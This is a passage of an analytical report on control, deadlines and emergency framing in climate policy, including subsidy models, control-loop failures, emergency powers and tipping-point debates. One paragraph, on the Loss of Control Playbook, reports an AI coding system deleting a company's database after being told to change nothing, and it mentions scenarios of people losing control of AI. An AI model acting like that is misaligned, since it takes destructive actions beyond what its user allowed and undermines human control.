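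*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes lakes where people can postpone this choice indefinitely from lakes where they must make it by a fixed date.

### A clean technology with 11 years left

Another of Heitzig and colleagues' models shows a case where people have neither full control nor none. A dirty technology and a clean one do the same job, and each becomes cheaper as companies produce more of it. With the values they chose, sales divide like this:

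clean sales / dirty sales = k × v^2.5

- v is the total past production of the clean technology divided by that of the dirty one.
- k is 1 without a subsidy. A subsidy that halves the cost of the clean technology raises it to 2⁵ = 32.

The clean technology catches up when its sales are high compared with its past production, or when k × v^2.5 is greater than v. Without a subsidy, v must be above 1, so the technology that is already ahead wins. With the subsidy, v only has to be above about 0.1. When v is between about 0.1 and 1, the clean technology dies out unless it is subsidized.

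Suppose companies have produced 50 units of the dirty technology and 10 of the clean one, so v is 0.2, and total sales stay at 5 units a year. Without a subsidy, the clean technology gets less than 2% of sales and v keeps falling. The table shows how long the subsidy would have to last before the clean technology could compete without it.

| Subsidy starts | Years of subsidy needed |
|---|---|
| Now | 14 |
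| In 5 years | 38 |
| In 10 years | About 200 |
| After about 11 years | It never succeeds |

A government that waits ten years can still succeed in theory, but it would have to pay the subsidy for two centuries. Control may therefore become too expensive to use long before T runs out. The 11 years also apply only to this subsidy. A subsidy that cut the cost to a quarter would work until v fell to about 0.01.

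As with the carbon budget, the timing test gives the wrong answer. The subsidy takes 14 years and the government has 11 years left, so the ratio is 1.3 and the government appears to have lost control. But a subsidy that starts now will succeed, because it changes what people buy in the first year.

### How control fails when there is enough time

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop with three steps. Someone senses what is happening, decides what to do, and intervenes, then starts again by sensing the result. The loop can fail at any step.

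| Step | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Old information | A party relies on a poll from before a scandal. |
| Sensing | Biased information | A bus company cuts routes using data from its app, which few elderly passengers use. |
| Deciding | Rigidity | A truck driver sees ice on the road but does not slow down. |
| Deciding | Paralysis | A paramedic cannot choose between several critically injured patients. |
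| Intervening | Breakdown | The truck's brakes fail. |
| Intervening | Wrong time | An infection spreads while a doctor waits for the right antibiotic. |
| Intervening | Wrong place | France fortifies its border with Germany, and the German army goes through Belgium. |

Only the delayed antibiotic is mainly a problem of timing. Paralysis also lengthens τ, but the other failures can happen to people who act quickly. For example, the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, was ready before the invasion.

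A decision can also make the problem worse. A microphone in front of its own speaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again. A faster loop would not help here, because each round adds to the noise.

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires more than a working loop. People must also be able to set new goals when old ones fail, the people and systems they rely on must pursue compatible goals, and they must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. A slow reaction is one kind of insufficient capacity. For example, a heater cannot keep a room warm through a blizzard if it is too weak or if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year, and fixing one of these problems does not make up for the other.

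### How bad a loss is and how long it lasts

People also disagree about whether "lost" means lost for good. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two influential definitions for AI. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost whenever people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, it is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it. In one case, an AI coding system deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European definition, but it was not one under the report's, because regaining control was simple.

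Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss instead. They consider severity, which means how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which means how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They draw its upper limit at damage of about $1.4 billion, based on a threshold that the American government has used for national emergencies.
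- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These degrees describe what happens after control fails, which the timing test leaves out. A city that misses a deadline and loses electricity for a week has lost much less than one that the sea will cover for thousands of years, even if τ / T was the same for both.

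A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The review used the same estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both scales, and the data cannot yet show how the two differ. A brief disaster and a mild but permanent loss would both be hard to place. The review also left out human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain, although a gradual loss of influence could be very persistent without causing a sudden disaster.

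Even a severe loss may leave people able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to survive and rebuild afterwards. Each has its own deadline. Seed stores and spare transformers help people recover from a disaster rather than prevent it, but people still have to build them beforehand.

### Whether the ratio settles the question

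When τ is greater than T, people have certainly lost control of an outcome only if their response has no effect until it is complete and no other available response is faster. The subsidy and cuts in emissions both have some effect before they are complete, so neither meets the first condition.

People who have lost control of one outcome may still control a later or smaller one, and they can also choose a new goal. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist stuck in traffic who will miss a flight but can save most of the holiday by booking a later flight. Heitzig and colleagues similarly suggest that people who cannot keep conditions acceptable should repeat the analysis with a less ambitious standard. Lowering the standard is sensible when the first one is out of reach, but people could also use it to hide a failure by calling whatever they can still achieve acceptable.

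When τ is less than T, people have enough time to intervene but may still lack control. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Chin and colleagues note that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in 2.5 seconds if it brakes hard, which gives a τ/T of about 0.45. The car had enough time to stop, but its system did not detect that it needed to.

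A response can also fail because it is too weak or because somebody blocks it. Suppose that a plan has a 90% chance of being fast enough, a 70% chance of being strong enough if it is fast enough, and a 60% chance of getting past its opponents if it is both. The chance that it works is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. An estimate based only on timing would be 90%.

### Why the emergency score can mislead

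Lenton and colleagues' emergency score, E, multiplies an event's probability, p, and damage, D, by the ratio of reaction time to time left to intervene, τ / T. Suppose p is 0.5, D is 100 and τ is 30 years. E is 25 if T is 60 years and rises to 500 if T is 3 years, even though a response that has no effect until it is complete would then be too late to prevent the damage.

This makes E a poor guide to where effort should go. Suppose a government faces three such dangers, with the same p and D, and can afford to shorten the response to one of them from 30 years to 20.

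| T | E before | E after | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 25 | 17 | None, because 30 years was fast enough |
| 25 years | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 years | 500 | 333 | None, because 20 years is still too slow |

If the government chose the danger with the highest score, or the one whose score would fall most, it would spend the money on the third danger and prevent nothing. The money would help only with the second danger, because there it would make the response fast enough.

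The formula also leaves the meaning of p unclear. If p is the probability of the event when nobody responds, it doesn't reflect whether the response will work. If p already accounts for the planned response, a late response raises p, and multiplying by τ / T counts the lateness twice.

One reply is that E measures how alarmed people should be, not where they should spend money. Lenton and colleagues present it as a definition of an emergency, and a danger 3 years away deserves more immediate attention than one 60 years away. A high score could also prompt people to look for a faster response or protect themselves from the damage.

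The formula works better for protection than for prevention. Suppose building shelters would halve D. With 3 years left, this lowers E by 250 and reduces the expected damage by 25, if people can build them in time. With 60 years left, it lowers E by only 12.5, and the shelters may be unnecessary because the main response can prevent the event. In this case, the larger fall in E corresponds to the larger benefit.

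But people cannot tell from the score alone whether to prevent the event or prepare for it. An E of 500 could come from a danger with 3 years left and a response that takes 30, in which case the response would finish too late and people need a different plan. The same score could come from a danger that is ten times as damaging but leaves 30 years for the same response, which can still finish just in time if it starts immediately.

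<!-- For the editor: (1) The paper by Sienicki and Sienicki is dated 8 October 2026, a day after this report's date. Please check that it is out before publishing. (2) The three years for the field, the 0.1 limit for the clean technology and the subsidy table are my own calculations from Heitzig and colleagues' equations, the table with constant total sales. They print the field's managed state as (0, 0.79), but their equations give (0.79, 0), which I used. (3) The dam, ten-state, power-plant and emergency-score examples use invented numbers, apart from the p, D, τ and T in your brief. -->

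## Objections to speaking of emergencies and deadlines

Lenton and colleagues define an emergency by a formula that most people who hear the word have never seen. Some critics say "emergency", "deadline" and "tipping point" misdescribe climate change. Others say these words make people respond badly, which could be true even if the words are accurate.

### Whether an emergency has to begin suddenly

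Maloy (2024), in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, argues that climate change is neither an emergency nor a crisis. Drawing on dictionaries from the past 60 years, Maloy defines an emergency as a danger that begins suddenly and requires an immediate response, and a crisis as a turning point after which things get decisively better or worse. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union were soon going to either make a deal or go to war.

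Greenhouse gases have been building up since the nineteenth century, so the danger did not begin suddenly. Maloy also sees no decisive moment ahead, because most of the effect of today's emissions will come only after a couple of decades and will continue for generations. Acting fast therefore cannot immediately stop the harm. Maloy suggests calling climate change a political epic, a long collective effort with no clear beginning and perhaps no clear end. The Cold War was such an epic, and it included several crises and emergencies.

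Under the formula, an emergency doesn't have to be sudden. It depends on the damage, its probability and the ratio of reaction time to time left, so a dam that has been weakening for 50 years is an emergency in the week before it fails.

This shows that Lenton and colleagues use the word consistently, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because other people may not understand the word as a journal defines it. Maloy worries that people who believe they are in an emergency will look for remedies that work quickly. For warming, that mostly means reflecting sunlight, which could replace the slower work of cutting emissions.

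Maloy also objects to the timescale. Lenton and colleagues wrote that action now could spread ten metres of sea-level rise over 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Maloy doubts that such a distant danger can be a political emergency, because politics works in months, years or at most generations. But the deadline for action comes long before the harm and falls well within that range. On the carbon budget for 2 °C, a 30-year decline in emissions has to begin within three years, by about the end of 2029, to avoid the faster melting.

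Maloy's argument about uncertainty is stronger. If nobody knows when the time to intervene will run out, no particular year looks decisive, and a call to act now sounds much the same every year.

### Whether the word is too hopeful

*This is not an 'emergency'*, an essay by the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author, objects that the word is too optimistic. In an emergency, people drop everything, fix the problem and go back to normal. Read and his co-author think that an emergency effort might have worked 40 years ago, but that a stable climate is not coming back. People who try to stay in emergency mode for the rest of their lives will burn out.

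In a longer version of the essay, Read and Knorr add that leaders who declare an emergency and then carry on as before teach the public that they do not mean it. They describe a city that declared a climate emergency and later a housing emergency. Its council now spends most of its time on housing. Read himself had called for emergency language in a newspaper article 14 years earlier.

The city's example is weak evidence, because its council might have neglected the climate just as much without the declaration. Researchers could test the claim by comparing similar places with and without declarations. Lazar and Wallace (2025) count 2,364 governments, from towns to nations, that had declared climate emergencies by late 2024 (*Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*).

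Spratt defends the word "emergency" in *Reclaiming “Climate Emergency”* (2023). The 2008 book *Climate Code Red* used it to describe both the state of the climate and a response in which governments lead decisively and intervene in markets. Spratt thinks widespread disruption is now inevitable, so he does not promise a return to normal either. He and Read agree about much of the danger and disagree mainly about whether the word helps.

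A long task can also begin with a short emergency effort, and starting to cut emissions one year earlier is worth as much as finishing two years earlier. A government could work in emergency mode for two or three years to pass the laws and sign the contracts, then return to a pace that people can sustain for decades. This would address Read's worry about burnout, as long as leaders said from the start that the work would continue after the emergency mode ended.

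### Emergency powers

Most climate emergency declarations are symbolic, but a legal state of emergency lets a government do things that the law normally forbids. In January 2025, the *Journal of Democracy* published a debate about whether climate change could justify one.

Lazar and Wallace argue that climate change does not justify emergency powers. In their view, such powers are for situations that are urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary, so that ordinary lawmaking is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but, they write, "There is time to make laws."

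Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that requiring emergencies to be sudden and brief is ad hoc. He imagines scientists finding an asteroid that is likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century and that countries could deflect only by starting now and working for decades. This would be neither sudden nor brief, yet he thinks it would be an emergency that could justify special powers. He also argues that the time left to prevent devastating climate change is running out quickly.

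Both sides accept that emergency powers must be necessary and must have a reasonable chance of working. For a response that has to finish within the time left, T, these conditions become:

τₑ ≤ T < τₒ

- τₑ is the reaction time with emergency powers.
- τₒ is the reaction time with ordinary laws.

Suppose a country could replace its power plants in 30 years under ordinary laws and in 27 with emergency powers. With 40 years left it would finish in time without the powers, and with 20 it would be late even with them, so they make the difference only if the time left is at least 27 years but less than 30. The range is narrow because emergency powers shorten the decision but do little to speed up construction.

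A government could also override local objections to wind farms and power lines. Lazar and Wallace doubt that this would save much time, because people who cannot speak at a council meeting may go to court instead.

The answer therefore depends on the temperature goal. Mittiga writes that an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C requires annual emissions to fall 80% by 2030. He attributes this figure to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but its 2018 report on 1.5 °C said net carbon dioxide emissions had to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level. Only about four years remain to make even that smaller cut, so emergency powers would probably fail his own condition that they have a reasonable chance of success. They would have a better chance of meeting a 2 °C goal, but ordinary laws might also be fast enough for that. On the carbon budget figures above, parliaments have about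 three years to pass such laws, so Lazar and Wallace are right that there is time, though not much.

The asteroid example shows that an emergency need not be sudden, but a parliament with decades to spare could pass an ordinary law to pay for the mission. Special powers would be necessary only if it refused. Lazar and Wallace say that supporters of climate emergency powers really believe that democracies *will* not act, rather than that they *cannot*. Lazar and Wallace regard using emergency powers for that reason as a rejection of democracy.

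Mittiga points out that yearly global emissions have grown by more than half since 1992, when countries agreed to a convention on limiting them. But he denies favouring authoritarian rule. He prefers disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, whose members would ideally be chosen by lot. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace say that they don't endorse existing institutions as they are, either.

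There is a better reason for requiring brevity than Mittiga allows. Lazar and Wallace describe how leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic repeatedly used emergency powers to get around political deadlock. This made rule by decree seem normal, and in 1933 it helped Hitler replace constitutional protections with emergency rule. Mittiga would limit the powers to what the danger requires and accept rules on transparency and accountability. But such limits are harder to enforce for 30 years than for 30 days, because several governments will inherit the powers and some may want them for other purposes.

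### Whether climate deadlines are false

In October 2018, the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned the early end of that range into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls this deadline artificial.

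The headlines gave only part of a range of 12 to 34 years, and they wrongly presented 1.5 °C as a threshold for sudden disaster. Governments chose that limit, and Asayama and colleagues expect most of the damage to be intermittent, slow and gradual.

Twelve years was also too long as a deadline for starting to cut emissions, because it was an estimate of when the world might reach the limit. To stay below the limit on the 2019 carbon budget, a 20-year decline in emissions had to begin within two and a half years. Anyone who took the headlines to mean that action could wait until 2030 would have overestimated T by about eight years.

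Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a deadline that had already passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Their warning was about what would still be achievable after that date, so the absence of a sudden disaster in 2020 does not show that they were wrong.

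Aengenheyster and colleagues estimated the latest year in which moderate emissions cuts could begin and still have a two-in-three chance of meeting each Paris goal. Their dates were 2018 for 1.5 °C and 2035 for 2 °C, so the 2020 deadline was two years too late for the first goal and 15 years early for the second.

### Whether deadlines backfire

An accurate deadline can still lead people to respond badly, and a false one can spur them on. Asayama and colleagues describe several ways in which a deadline might do harm:

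- Politicians may move the deadline instead of meeting it. They could count a temperature limit as met if warming exceeds it and later returns, or they could reflect sunlight to delay the crossing.
- People may neglect whatever the deadline does not measure, such as whether a policy is fair.
- People may stop believing scientists if the date passes and they see no disaster.
- People who already worry about the climate may respond to the warning, while others dismiss it as alarmist.

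Haueis (2024), in *Climate concepts for supporting political goals of mitigation and adaptation*, reports a similar argument by Mike Hulme, who wrote in 2019 that emergency language leads policymakers to equate human well-being with lower carbon emissions, which leaves out problems such as biodiversity loss and migration.

Moving a deadline is sometimes legitimate. If a country halves its emissions, its remaining carbon budget lasts twice as long, and a slow ice sheet can survive for some time above its threshold. The extension is real if people can still prevent the outcome they wanted to avoid, but it is only a relabelling if they have exceeded the limit, suffered the harm and redefined success. Reflecting sunlight falls somewhere between the two. It delays warming, but Asayama and colleagues describe this as borrowing time, which works only if large-scale carbon removal follows.

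There is little evidence that deadlines backfire. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research in which people short of time concentrate harder on the task in front of them, neglect other things and borrow too much. They infer that climate deadlines may have the same effects, but do not measure those effects. They also accept that the 2018 deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, since school strikes and other protests spread after it.

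### The case against "tipping points"

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers apply the term "tipping point" to too many different things, including ocean currents, electric cars and food waste. Even the climate examples differ from one another. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale. The decline of Arctic summer sea ice often appears on lists of tipping points, though it seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

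They also object that the term implies an exact threshold where there may not be one. In some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another, even with identical emissions. Such a model has no single level of warming at which the circulation collapses, so more research could not find one.

Their third objection is that tipping points do not lead to action. Governments tend to change policy after events that everyone can see, as New York did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told the news site Grist that nobody will ever announce that the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing today. Many people also confuse the political limit of 1.5 °C with a physical tipping point. The Financial Times' *‘Magic numbers’ are clouding the climate debate* (2022) reports Kopp's worry that people will feel hopeless as the world approaches such numbers. He and his colleagues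 prefer to speak of "potential surprises".

Tim Lenton, who led the *Nature* article with the formula, replied in Grist that tipping points are real and that the paper could give readers the impression that they are not. He said that it misrepresented efforts to clarify the term, and that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risks. Other researchers accept part of the criticism. *To tip or not to tip* (2026) says that ambiguous or overly narrow definitions are causing confusion, but it keeps the term and proposes a better definition: a persistent, nonlinear, feedback-driven transition in a system under outside pressure.

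The lack of an exact threshold weakens any claim that a particular temperature or date is the last chance. Researchers can still apply a timing test by estimating the probability of a collapse within the time that a response takes. Neither side has much evidence on whether the language leads to action. Lenton relies on his own experience, and Kopp and colleagues present many of their claims about the language's effects as hypotheses for others to test.

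### Cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold is

Laboratory games provide firmer evidence on how people respond to thresholds. In a typical game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. If the fund falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a loss.

An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters. Ten players have £50 each, and each will lose £30 if their shared fund falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is £100, they can contribute £10 each. A player who then gave £1 less would save £1 but lose £30, so nobody wants to hold back if the others pay.

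Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between £50 and £150. Holding back £1 raises the chance of falling short by only one percentage point, which on average costs the player 30p and the group £3. Each player therefore gains by holding back. If all ten reason this way, they contribute nothing and lose £30 each, although contributing £15 each would have prevented the loss.

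| Where the threshold may lie | Average loss from holding back £1 | Does holding back pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly £100 | £30 | No |
| £90 to £110 | £1.50 | No |
| £80 to £120 | 75p | Yes |
| £50 to £150 | 30p | Yes |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the threshold is known and the loss could be anything from £15 to £45, a player who holds back £1 still loses £30 on average.

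Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found this pattern in experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Fear of a known threshold made cooperation "virtually assured", according to the paper, even when players did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. Players in such games also propose a target and pledge an amount before they pay. Their payments closely match what they said when the threshold is known, but when it is uncertain they pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge.

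Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to make cooperation fail. In theory, cooperation succeeds when the range of uncertainty is below a dividing line, £30 in the example, and fails when it is above. Narrowing the range from £100 to £40 would be a great scientific achievement, but a selfish player would act differently only if the range crossed that line, for instance by narrowing from £40 to £20.

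These results support Kopp and colleagues' doubt that tipping points can motivate governments. Estimates of the Atlantic circulation's threshold are so far apart that each country can hope its own emissions will make no difference. The results also suggest that a false deadline might work. People who wrongly believe that disaster begins at exactly 1.5 °C have a stronger incentive to cooperate than people who know the truth, at least until warming passes 1.5 °C and they learn they were wrong.

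*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* proposes the more honest remedy of using early warnings to narrow the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, study how such warnings affect cooperation when the threshold can move. By the logic of the example, a warning would have to be precise enough to bring the range inside the dividing line. The forecast that the Atlantic circulation will reach its threshold between 2034 and 2128 is far from precise, since it spans 94 years.

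People may also be unsure when they have to reach a target, which is closer to uncertainty about T. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested this with groups trying to avoid a tipping point. When the deadline was uncertain, players responded more to what others in their group had done, and behaviour became more polarised. Uncertainty about the date may therefore change how people cooperate without simply making them give up.

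The games leave out much of real politics. Players lose only small sums, and they don't have to answer to voters or negotiate for decades as governments do. Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their players that the game was about the climate, so the results reflect incentives rather than attitudes to warming. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) adds that the earlier experiments gave players known probabilities. Governments have no reliable odds for the collapse of an ice sheet.

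### What alarming messages do to people

Studies of wording have found small and inconsistent effects. Haueis describes an experiment by Feldman and Hart in which Americans found social media posts about "climate change" more credible and newsworthy than posts about a "climate emergency". In another study, American students were the most sceptical and least concerned when asked about a "climate crisis", but a survey of Taiwanese adults found no difference between "crisis" and "change". Haueis prefers "climate crisis", which he considers less neutral than "change" and less urgent than "emergency", but he warns against overestimating the power of single words.

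Kopp and colleagues discuss two studies that looked specifically at tipping points. Bellamy (2023) surveyed the British public and found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond effectively. The survey doesn't show that hearing about tipping points caused the doubt. Formanski and colleagues (2022) tested for such an effect by randomly dividing people into three groups. They told one group that the climate would change steadily, told another that it could tip, and gave the third no information. The first two groups did not differ significantly in how far they thought people could control climate change or do anything effective about it. This result is evidence against a strong discouraging effect, but also against the hope that tipping points motivate people.

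The degree of urgency may matter more than the word used to convey it. Haueis reports that Wilson and Orlove reviewed experiments and observational studies and concluded that people become more motivated and efficient as urgency rises from low to moderate. High urgency seems counterproductive and may lead to hasty decisions.

Participants in these experiments were never told that it was already too late. A useful test would be to tell one group only that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet can no longer be saved, and to tell a second group as well that cutting emissions can still slow sea level rise. If only the first group lost interest in cutting emissions, scientists could report the loss without discouraging people by also saying what people could still control.

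<!-- For the editor: (1) The researcher could not open either paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, so their group sizes, stakes and result figures are missing. The game with ten players and £50 is my own illustration of the logic, not their design. (2) No study of "too late" messages turned up. The nearest evidence is Formanski and Bellamy, reported through Kopp and colleagues, and the wording studies, reported through Haueis. Hulme (2019) also comes through Haueis. (3) Only the opening of the abstract was available for Fernández Domingos and colleagues and for Hurlstone and colleagues, so the first result rests on the title and the second has no result. (4) The condition for emergency powers and the 27 and 30 years are my own. (5) The 45% comes from the IPCC's 2018 special report, which was not among the researcher's pages. -->
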